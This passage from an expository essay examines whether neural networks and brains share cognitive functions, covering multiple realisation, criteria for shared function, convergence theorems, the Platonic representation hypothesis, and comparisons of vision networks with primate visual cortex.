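Brains and chips are physically very different, so premise 2 requires F to be possible in more than one kind of material. Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in 1967 by arguing that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, although they are unlikely to share one type of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* also lists programmed computers and extraterrestrials made of green slime as possible realisers.

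In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that clear cases of multiple realization are rarer than philosophers have assumed. They require two systems to do the same thing by different mechanisms. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't qualify, because both pull the cork in the same way. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two hinged wings are a better example.

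A well-known case shows how both requirements can fail. Surgeons redirected the visual input of young ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. This seemed to show that quite different brain tissue could support vision, but as Polger recounts, skeptics replied that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. The function was less similar, and the tissue less different, than they first appeared.

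Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, adds that a demanding function limits what kinds of system can perform it. Brain cells send signals chemically and electrically while managing their energy supply, and these processes are thoroughly intertwined. Cao doubts that any very different material could do everything that a brain does. However, Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow capacities under restricted conditions, and cites networks that model vision as relatively successful alternative realisations. The criticism is therefore a serious problem for the claim that a network reproduces a whole human mind, but a much smaller one for a claim about edge detection.

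### The grain problem

The grain problem affects functions as well as evolutionary pressures. How finely we choose to describe a function can decide whether a network has it before anyone runs an experiment. Holding an item in memory over a delay shows how much depends on this choice:

| Description of the function | What has it |
|---|---|
| A past input affects a later output | Brains, many networks, light switches |
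| A few items stay available for use, new ones can replace them, and too many interfere with one another | People, monkeys and perhaps some networks |
| Neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing through the delay, under the influence of dopamine | People, monkeys and perhaps other mammals |

Whether a brain and a network share a cognitive function depends on how much detail the description of that function includes. Almost anything fits the least detailed description, and only systems with brains fit the most detailed one. Everyday words such as "memory" don't specify how much detail is meant. Part of the dispute over Claude's global workspace is about how closely a workspace has to match the human one.

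William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale noticed in 1999 that people who argue for multiple realisation often describe mental states and brains at different levels of detail. Someone who concludes that humans and octopuses feel pain through different brain states has usually described the pain in less detail than the brains. As Cao summarises their argument, the brains also have much in common when described as loosely as the pain, and a closer description of the pain would reveal differences there too.

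The convergence argument can go wrong in the same way if the description of F changes between premises. Suppose a biologist shows that selection favoured a memory that holds several items and that the animal can update at will, and an engineer finds a network unit that stays active after its input ends. Premise 1 is true of the first function and premise 2 of the second, but no single F satisfies both.

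Undisputed cases help researchers choose how to describe a cognitive function. The description should be loose enough to include different animals that clearly share the function, and strict enough to exclude a light switch. Before looking inside the network, researchers should specify the capacity, the range of inputs, the intermediate variables and how changing those variables should affect the output. They should also decide what errors they expect and how close a match would count as success. If they decide these things afterwards, they can keep loosening the description until the network passes, and they may be projecting the function onto it.

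### Four hard cases

A *lookup table* can match behaviour perfectly without calculating anything. A table with 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries can store the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. It returns 95 for 36 + 59, as does a child who adds in columns, but nothing in the table corresponds to the 1 the child carries.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that holds conversations by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible sequences of 100 tokens, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Cao argues that such a machine lacks mental states because no physically possible table could have the right functional organisation. But children memorise a small table of sums like 6 + 9 and use it when they add longer numbers column by column. A network could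 likewise contain a lookup table and still, as a whole, be adding.

An aeroplane and a bird share part of a function. Both stay up because their wings push air downwards. A bird also flaps its wings to drive itself forwards, whereas an aeroplane uses engines. A bird that held its wings rigid would lose its thrust and could only glide or soar, but an aeroplane flies with rigid wings all the time. Whether planes fly as birds do therefore depends on whether the question is about lift or thrust.

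A child and a binary calculator both pass an overflow to the next column when they add, so they share a function on that description. The likeness is easy to overstate, though, because only the child carries tens. Their mistakes show the difference. If neither carries when adding 36 and 59, the child gets 85 and the calculator gets 31.

The last case is a *network that performs as well as a person but makes different errors*. Suppose each labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, we should expect them to be both right or both wrong on about 82 pictures:

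0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the person and the network agree on 84 pictures, κ is only 0.11, so they probably reach the same score by different methods. If they agree on 98, κ is 0.89, and they find nearly the same pictures hard. A low value doesn't prove that the methods differ, because errors can come from outside the function being studied. A child who adds well may misread a badly written 7, and the network may receive blurrier pictures than the person.

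### A criterion for premise 2

These cases suggest four conditions for saying that a brain and a network share a function, once a researcher has fixed the description:

1. **Same inputs and outputs.** They respond alike across the stated range, including on examples that the network didn't see in training.
2. **Same intermediate variables.** Activity inside each system tracks the same quantities on the way to the answer.
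3. **Same role when intervened on.** Changing one of those variables changes the output in the same way in both.
4. **Similar failures.** Damage, overload and difficult inputs produce similar kinds of error.

Suppose we want to know whether a network adds in columns. If it does, it should answer new sums correctly, and some pattern of its activity should reveal whether the ones digits add up to ten or more. The network may contain this information without using it, so we also have to test whether changing the pattern changes the answer. If we switch the pattern off during 36 + 59, the answer should fall from 95 to 85, with the last digit unchanged. If we switch it on during 31 + 52, which needs no carry, the answer should rise from 83 to 93. Weakening the pattern should cause mistakes mainly on sums that involve carrying.

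A network that meets only the first condition solves the same problem, perhaps by another method. The third condition is the most informative about causal role but the hardest to check in brains. Researchers can alter any unit in a network, but for brains they depend largely on animal experiments, patients with brain injuries, and stimulation that affects many cells at once. A claim about a function that only humans have may therefore rest on much better evidence about the network than about the brain.

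A layout like the fly's would not be enough for the odour networks to meet the criterion. Silencing one of a network's clusters would also have to impair it on the odours that cluster's receptor type responds to, and silencing the equivalent glomerulus would have to impair a fly in the same way.

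## Why a hard task might leave few good solutions

A network could meet all four conditions and still resemble a brain by coincidence. Premise 3, that the demands of a similar problem explain the resemblance, is convincing only if the problem has few good solutions. If many designs work equally well, a shared problem is no particular reason to expect two systems to end up alike.

### Edge filters

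Edge detection in vision is the best-known case and one of the oldest. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar edge detectors from photographs of natural scenes, without using any brain recordings.

They looked for a set of patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on that could rebuild any small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum. They also wanted each patch to need only a few of the patterns, hence the method's name, sparse coding. It minimises

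E = Σₚ (I(p) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(p))² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

I(p) is the brightness of pixel p, and aᵢ is the weight on pattern i. The squared term measures how badly the weighted sum reproduces the patch. The function S penalizes weights that differ from zero, and λ sets how much sparseness matters compared with accuracy.

Suppose a patch of 4 × 4 pixels has values of +1 in the left half and −1 in the right half, and S(a) = |a|. If each pattern covers a single pixel, rebuilding the patch takes 16 weights of size 1, for a penalty of 16λ. An edge pattern of the same overall strength (the squares of its values also add up to 1) has values of +¼ on the left and −¼ on the right. It rebuilds the patch with a single weight of 4, for a penalty of 4λ. Natural scenes are full of edges, so edge patterns keep the penalty low for most patches, and Olshausen and Field's procedure converged on them.

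Yamins and Nayebi (2026) recall in *Contravariance Theory* that similar edge filters appeared in the early layers of AlexNet, a network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Its designers trained it to name the objects in photographs and did not require sparse activity. Early layers also seem to be fairly interchangeable between networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the first part of one image network to the last part of another through a fitted linear connection. The combined network still worked, and early layers were easier to swap than later ones.

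This is strong evidence for premise 3 in the case of edge detection. It is weaker evidence about the rest of vision, because edge filters seem to follow from what photographs contain, almost regardless of how the system uses them. Recognising a face from a new angle takes many further steps, and extending premise 3 to those steps requires an argument that the difficulty of the task itself limits the number of good solutions.

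### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the number of solutions to a task falls as its difficulty rises, which they call the *contravariance principle*. For example, a great many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Two networks that sort the photographs well are therefore more likely to resemble each other than two that can tell the shapes apart.

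On one definition, task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The harder task then cannot have more solutions, but its solutions may still be very different from each other. For example, every solution of x² = 4 also satisfies x² ≤ 4, so the equation is the harder problem. It has only two solutions, −2 and 2, while the inequality has infinitely many, but those two are as far apart as any two solutions of the inequality.

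Cao and Yamins offer the principle as a heuristic and do not claim that any task has only one solution. They also warn that animals may all share one solution because of their ancestry, even though others would have worked. A network trained on the same task could then succeed without resembling any brain. They think object recognition is demanding enough to avoid this problem, partly because many approaches failed before researchers found one that worked.

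Some experimental support comes from recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Ann Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made separately trained networks more similar in their activity but more different in their weights. Task difficulty apparently constrained what the networks computed more than it constrained their weights.

### From similar layers to matching units

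Yamins and Nayebi have since proved a version of the principle. Their theorems compare two networks, A and B, at two levels of strictness. In both networks, each unit passes its weighted sum z through a fixed function such as the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero.

Two layers are *weakly aligned* if one fixed linear map, plus a constant, converts A's sums into B's for every input in the task:

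z_B = T z_A + a

The map must also keep different patterns of activity distinct. Under weak alignment, a unit in B may correspond to a mixture of many units in A. Under *strong alignment*, each unit in B corresponds to a single unit in A, though its position in the layer and the scale of its activity may differ. If A had an edge detector and a colour detector, a strongly aligned B would have them too, but a weakly aligned B might have two units that each respond to a blend of edge and colour.

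Strong alignment sounds like a much greater demand, but the two can coincide, and a pair of very small networks shows why. Network A has units with sums u and v. Network B has units with sums u + v and u − v. The layers are weakly aligned, since it is easy to convert either pair of sums into the other. Now apply the ReLU, hold v at 1, and let u increase:

| u | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
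| A: ReLU(u) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A: ReLU(v) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: ReLU(u + v) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B: ReLU(u − v) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On a graph, the output of A's first unit has a kink at u = 0, where it starts to rise, while B's outputs have kinks at −1 and 1. The next layer can multiply these outputs by weights, add them together and add constants, but none of this moves a kink sideways. A kink disappears only if its output's weight is zero or another kink at the same place cancels it. So no linear map can turn A's outputs into B's, and the networks no longer agree after the ReLU. To stay weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU, they need kinks in the same places, so their units must match.

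The argument works only if the task makes the kinks matter. If u never fell below 1, every line in the table would be straight over the range in use, and a linear map could convert A's outputs into B's after all. Yamins and Nayebi therefore call a ReLU unit's axis *used* if the inputs fall on both sides of its kink and the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. They measure the difficulty of a task by m, the smallest number of used axes that a layer needs for a network of that general design to reach a given loss. Their weak–strong equivalence theorem states that if A reaches that loss, the two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and the relevant kinks are distinct and in use, then

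share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in A's earlier layer. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 of them, at least 80% have a match. A second version covers networks whose weak alignment is only approximate.

This still assumes that the layers are weakly aligned. The zippering theorems derive that alignment from agreement between two networks at their last layer, provided every layer is *minimal*, meaning roughly that its units are distinct and none is redundant. If the networks differed at an earlier layer, the nonlinear steps would generally carry the difference forward to the last layer. Networks that agree at the last layer therefore have matching units at each earlier layer in the comparison. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling in it.

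The name comes from an earlier observation by Imran Thobani and colleagues. They trained AlexNet-like networks starting from different random weights and found that the networks' layers were close to linearly aligned before each nonlinear step, less aligned after it, and more aligned again at the next layer, like the two sides of a zip.

### Whether brains and large networks qualify

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for hard tasks "convergent evolution is probably inevitable". The theorems support this for networks that meet their conditions, but it is uncertain how closely real systems meet them.

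The theorems depend on the share of a layer's units that the task requires, so large networks may still meet their conditions despite having far more weights than they need. Yamins and Nayebi expect this share to be moderate or high in practice because larger models keep improving when they also receive more data and computing power, which suggests that the additional capacity is useful. They have not measured the share for any real network, but propose doing so by removing units or narrowing layers until performance drops.

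They speculate that evolution favours minimality in brains because it saves energy. But neurons are noisy and some die, so a brain with no spare capacity would be fragile.

The systems also need comparable designs. The main theorems cover layered networks with ReLUs or a smooth equivalent, and allow for differences in depth and width. The cortex differs from these networks in that its neurons fire in discrete spikes and many of its connections run backwards. Even in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the theorems predict matching components only in some places. They don't predict matches between individual coordinates of the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the network adds its output.

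Agreement at the last layer may be the hardest condition to meet. Two classifiers with the same 1,000 categories have comparable outputs, but a monkey's visual system produces no list of category scores. It also helps the animal reach, climb and avoid danger, so its task only partly overlaps with a photograph classifier's.

Small disagreements at the end can also allow larger ones in earlier layers. In the version of the zippering theorem that tolerates errors, each step back multiplies the permitted squared error by L², where L limits how much a mismatch can grow between layers. If L were 2 at every layer, the permitted squared error would grow 1,024-fold over five layers. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for standard architectures, so the theorem might guarantee nothing useful for deep ones. They also acknowledge that training doesn't choose weights at random and could in principle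 favour the exceptional cases. The theorems explain how a hard task could force two systems to match, but they do not establish that any particular brain and network had to match.

### Convergence without a shared task

Huh and colleagues go further and propose that networks converge even when they learn from different kinds of data. Because pictures and sentences both reflect the same world, the argument goes, models represent that world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. They call this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall.

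"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three pressures towards convergence. A model that performs many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, much as the contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And training favours simple solutions, which excludes many complicated ones that would fit the data equally well.

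They also prove a result for an idealised world. Some models learn by telling apart observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data, such a model represents observations a and b so that

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The left side measures how similar the representations of a and b are, and the fraction is how often a and b occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If snow and sledges occur together eight times as often as chance, the logarithm is log 8, whether the counts come from photographs or sentences. An image model and a language model therefore end up with the same similarities, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues concede that real data don't meet this condition. A sentence cannot convey everything about a solar eclipse, and no picture means "I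 believe in the freedom of speech".

They tested the hypothesis on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. They then measured the fraction of items shared by the two sets. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest average was only 0.16, although chance would give about 0.01.

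Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have no real similarity. Wide layers produce more accidental similarity when the sample is small. Deep models give researchers more chances to find a good match, because researchers usually report the best pair of layers. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 pairs, and comparing it with a 48-layer model gives 576.

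To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the analysis many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data usually produce. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares representations as a whole, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

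Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 items, a picture of a car may have a few other vehicles as its neighbours because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The nearest neighbours might now be cars in the same pose for the vision model, but captions about the same make for the language model. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well in the larger collections, so the measure still worked. Agreement between vision and language models also held up if the number of neighbours grew with the collection. The two kinds of model apparently share broad categories but organise the details differently.

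Koepke and colleagues also reported that among recent language models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer go with closer agreement with vision models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues traced much of this to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a model's score on a broad knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when the captions were cut to a tenth of their length. They found no significant correlation for mathematical problems. However, they also used samples of 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their result restores the trend in broad agreement but does not answer the objection about detail.

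*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no settled view of what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it could represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it could represent "horse or dimly lit cow". Finding the same state in two models doesn't settle which of these it represents.

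The remaining evidence gives the convergence argument limited support. It suggests that the structure of the world can lead systems with different inputs to form similar broad categories. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they tend to photograph and describe the same things, so some of the agreement may reflect human interests inherited from the data.

### Compression and the cost of exceptions

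A different explanation for convergence is limited resources. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue that brains and networks both need to predict a varied environment without storing everything that has happened. Both must therefore compress their experience, and they do this best by relying on regularities that hold across many situations.

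Dittrich and Kinne take their measure from information theory, in which an outcome that a model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record. Suppose one network recognises cows by the grass around them. It gives the right answer a probability of 99% when a cow is on grass, which takes about 0.01 bits, but only 1% when the cow is on a beach, which takes 6.6 bits. Another network uses the cow's shape and gives the right answer a probability of 90% everywhere, which takes 0.15 bits. The grass rule needs fewer bits on average while unusual settings make up less than about 2% of the pictures, and more after that. Dittrich and Kinne call the extra bits an "exception tax", and predict a similar crossover for brains and networks.

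They take seriously the simpler explanation that similar images, tasks and architectures account for all the resemblance. To test this, they propose keeping the data and architecture fixed while varying the changes a network is trained on, such as shifts in lighting or background. If the simpler explanation is right, ordinary accuracy should predict how closely the network resembles the brain, whereas on their account the resemblance should also depend on how well those changes match the ones animals encounter. They also expect some differences between networks and brains, because brains have limited energy, which favours sparse signals.

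The argument gives good reason to expect two systems to track the same things, such as an object's shape instead of the grass behind it. They may still encode shape differently, since several codes can be equally short.

### The same output from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two networks that do the same thing in different ways. The images come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. A small network generates each picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. One of the most striking pictures was a skull.

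Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same architecture, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent until its picture of the skull looked identical. Inside the bred network, symmetry appeared early, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight opened the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. The trained network showed no symmetry until its final layer, and changing its weights only distorted the picture. They call its organisation *fractured*, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because pieces that should be independent affect one another.

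The difference has practical consequences. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied networks that compute y = |x|. One can build such a network by hand so that a single weight k controls both halves of the graph:

y = k (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

They repeatedly trained networks towards a new slope and back, using only positive values of x. The hand-built networks kept the negative half largely intact, because changing k adjusts both sides together. Networks that had learned the function from scratch forgot much more of it. The bred picture networks also forgot less than their trained copies. By the standard of the previous section, networks with the same output can have different functions, because they respond differently to the same intervention.

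These results are consistent with the theorems. Drawing one skull is an easy task by their standard. The bred network needs only 24 distinct internal patterns to do it, so an architecture with room for many more could do it in many ways. But the results suggest that the solution a network reaches depends on the search process as well as the task. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing pictures whose offspring looked interesting, which favoured networks that could change in sensible ways, whereas gradient descent rewarded only the match with the finished picture.

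Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained copy when they examined other combinations of units and changed many weights together. This is evidence against the objection that the copy is just as orderly as the original and researchers are looking at the wrong combinations. A more promising objection is that fracture depends on the architecture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to these picture tasks, but only within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection.

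It is harder to tell whether large models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that its method of adding depended on what it was counting. Later models make such errors less often, but the skull shows that a network can perform well and still be badly organised.

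Recent work suggests that individual units are more orderly than previously thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence for *superposition*, the widely held idea that a network short of units packs unrelated concepts into the same one. A famous unit in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

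Many neurons that appear to mix unrelated features make sense once we know how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also improved the architecture of the image model behind much of the early evidence, without changing its size or training data. The share of easily interpreted units in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. The estimates for language models are preliminary and depend on how much weight one gives to faint responses and what counts as a single job.

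If Cammarata is right, it makes sense to look for matches between individual units, as the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi suggest. But units with clear functions can still belong to a fractured network. For example, a model could have one unit for counting pencils and another for counting chickens, but no general way to count.

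## Comparing vision networks with the brain

Yamins and Nayebi's theorems describe when two networks must match, but only recordings can show whether a network matches a brain. Researchers have made this comparison most often in vision. In monkeys and people, signals from the eyes pass through a series of areas called the ventral stream. V1 detects edges, V2 and V4 respond to more complex patterns, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) carries information about which object is in view.

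### Two measures of likeness

*Brain predictivity* measures how well a network's activity predicts the brain's. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, calculated it as follows:

1. Two macaques looked at 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second, while electrodes recorded the responses of 168 sites in IT.
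2. The researchers gave the same images to a network and recorded the output x of every unit in one layer.
3. For each site, they used some of the images to find the weighted sum of units that best matched its responses: predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c.
4. They kept those weights fixed, predicted the site's responses to the remaining images, and compared the predictions with the recordings.
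5. They corrected each site's score for noise and took the median across sites.

The correction is necessary because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image. If the predictions account for 30% of the variation in a site's responses, but only 60% of the total variation is repeatable, the corrected score is 50%. Brain-Score, a public ranking of models, uses a slightly different method. According to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), Brain-Score summarises the network's activity in 25 components before fitting the weights, and reports the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

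The fitted weights make this a lenient test. If a site responds to things that are round and furry, a network can predict its response with one unit for roundness and another for fur, even if no unit combines the two. The fit can also give a weight of zero to any unit that doesn't help.

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, avoids fitting by comparing distances between images. For each pair of images, researchers correlate the two patterns of activity across the brain area and subtract the result from 1, so that similar patterns have a small distance. They do the same for the network, then correlate the two sets of distances. Here is an invented example with three pictures:

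| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Network A's distances correlate almost perfectly with the brain's. The correlation for network B is −0.5, perhaps because the grass in both pictures leads it to group the cat with the car.

RSA and brain predictivity can disagree about the same network. If 900 of a layer's 1,000 units respond to colour, then colour will dominate the distances in RSA, whereas brain predictivity can be based on the other 100 units alone. Some researchers combine the methods by letting a network's components count unequally in RSA. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues did this for nine architectures and 62 pictures of objects in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. All nine predicted the brain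 data well after both training and fitting.

### Better recognition and better prediction

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted neural responses in IT. The correlation was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen designs, and 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for designs that recognised objects well. The search used no brain data. A larger network, found by a similar search, predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. Its second-highest layer predicted 51.7% of the variation in V4.

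The network predicted IT better than a hypothetical model given only each picture's category. The researchers used this comparison to test whether the network predicted IT only because both sort objects into categories.

The result supports premise 3 less than it seems to, though it encouraged the view that brains and networks converge on the same solution. The first round of candidates had random filter weights, and the search varied 57 design settings, such as the number of layers, so the process was closer to engineers choosing designs than to gradient descent. All the candidates had a layered, convolutional layout based on visual cortex. Yamins and colleagues concluded that this layout and the pressure to perform well had together produced the similarity, and that neither was enough alone.

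Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that networks trained by gradient descent followed the same trend until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph. At that point the best of them explained about half of the variation in IT responses. Since then, the most accurate networks have been worse at predicting IT. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

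*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, looked for the reason by testing 135 networks on recordings that showed which parts of a picture activated each site in IT. The monkeys' neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues associated with faces, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds. The evidence is detailed but narrow, since it comes from 95 neurons in face-selective patches of two monkeys, each shown 14 pictures.

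The researchers reversed the decline. In an online game, people had marked the parts of photographs they found most useful for recognising the object. The researchers then trained six networks with an additional penalty for relying on different parts, and these networks predicted IT better than any of the others. This suggests that the architecture was not the main obstacle. But these networks are poor evidence for convergence, because people taught them which parts of a picture to use.

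In comparisons with human brain scans, better vision models still tend to resemble the brain more closely. *Alignment between Brains and AI* found this trend across 594 vision models, and *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found it for human visual cortex. The second paper also reports that large vision models typically reach about 60% of the attainable score in areas that respond to bodies.

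These results don't necessarily contradict the recordings from monkeys. If similarity to the brain rises over most of the range and falls only among the most accurate networks, the overall correlation can still be positive. Scans also average the activity of many thousands of neurons, which may hide differences that electrodes can detect. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared hundreds of networks trained under controlled conditions. As networks grew, their behaviour became steadily more like that of primates, but their match with neural recordings levelled off rather than falling.

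### Size, training and images

Most comparisons use networks that differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one is more brain-like than another. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, varying its size, the length of its training and the type of image separately. They compared these versions with brain scans of eight people and with magnetic recordings that show the timing of brain activity in four others.

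Training made the largest difference. The average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.03 for the *untrained control*, the same network with random weights, and 0.09 after training, with a peak of 0.45 at the best location. A third of the final score therefore required no learning. Size mattered less, since increasing the number of weights about fifty-fold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion, raised the score only from 0.096 to 0.107.

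To test the effect of image type, the team trained identical networks on 10 million everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like, even though no brain evolved to process microscope images. This suggests that part of the likeness, like edge filters, comes from properties that many kinds of image share.

The network trained on everyday photographs still matched the brain most closely, even in V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because such photographs resemble what human brains are used to seeing. But the people in the scanner were also looking at everyday photographs, so the other two networks were tested on an unfamiliar kind of image. Some of the training photographs also came from Instagram, where people choose what to show and how to frame it, so the network may have inherited part of its advantage from human choices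 in the data.

The order in which the network came to resemble the brain is harder to attribute to design. After training, its early layers best predicted the brain's earliest responses, and its later layers best predicted later ones. The untrained network showed the reverse order, so the layered architecture alone could not have produced the trained network's order. During training, the network also came to resemble sensory areas first and prefrontal areas much later. The areas it matched last tend to be those that expand most between infancy and adulthood (correlation 0.88). The study covered only one family of networks, and other designs might develop differently.

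A vision network's learning process may be less brain-like than its activity. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) compares brain responses with the error signals that adjust a network's weights, and reports that these signals don't follow the order of the brain's visual areas, although the network's activity does. This finding is compatible with convergence, which allows the network and the brain to learn differently.

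### Why prediction is not enough

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers often make a logical mistake when they interpret such scores. The reasoning goes:

1. If a network works as the brain does, its activity will predict the brain's activity.
2. The network's activity predicts the brain's activity.
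3. Therefore, the network works as the brain does.

Concluding that a network works as the brain does because it predicts brain activity is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A quartz watch predicts the position of a pendulum clock's hands almost perfectly, but it has no pendulum. Only a failure to predict allows a valid inference. If a network that worked as the brain does would have to predict the brain's activity, then a network that fails to predict it works differently, assuming the measurements are good.

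The argument would work with the added premise that a network that works differently from the brain would not predict the brain's activity so well. In practice, it would be enough if such networks rarely predicted it that well. Suppose 90% of brain-like networks would reach a certain score. If only 10% of other networks would reach it, then reaching it multiplies the odds that a network is brain-like by 9. If 80% of other networks would reach it, reaching it multiplies those odds by only 1.125.

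The evidence suggests that the second case is closer to the truth for ordinary brain predictivity. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared networks with very different architectures and found that their scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.03. Networks that work differently from one another cannot all work as the brain does, at least at the level of detail where they differ. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that trained and random networks sometimes predict human visual cortex equally well while capturing different parts of its activity.

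Even networks that have never processed an image can predict activity in the brain's visual areas. Conwell (2024), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, gave captions to language models and used the models' activity to predict how macaques' visual areas responded to the corresponding pictures. The models predicted macaque and human brain responses in markedly similar ways. Since macaques have no language, captions and visual areas probably both reflect which things occur together in the world. A high score can therefore mean that two systems carry related information even though only one of them can see.

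The contravariance principle could in theory supply the missing premise for hard tasks, but it can't help if networks can easily pass the comparison itself. Much recent work therefore tries to make the comparison stricter.

### Stricter comparisons

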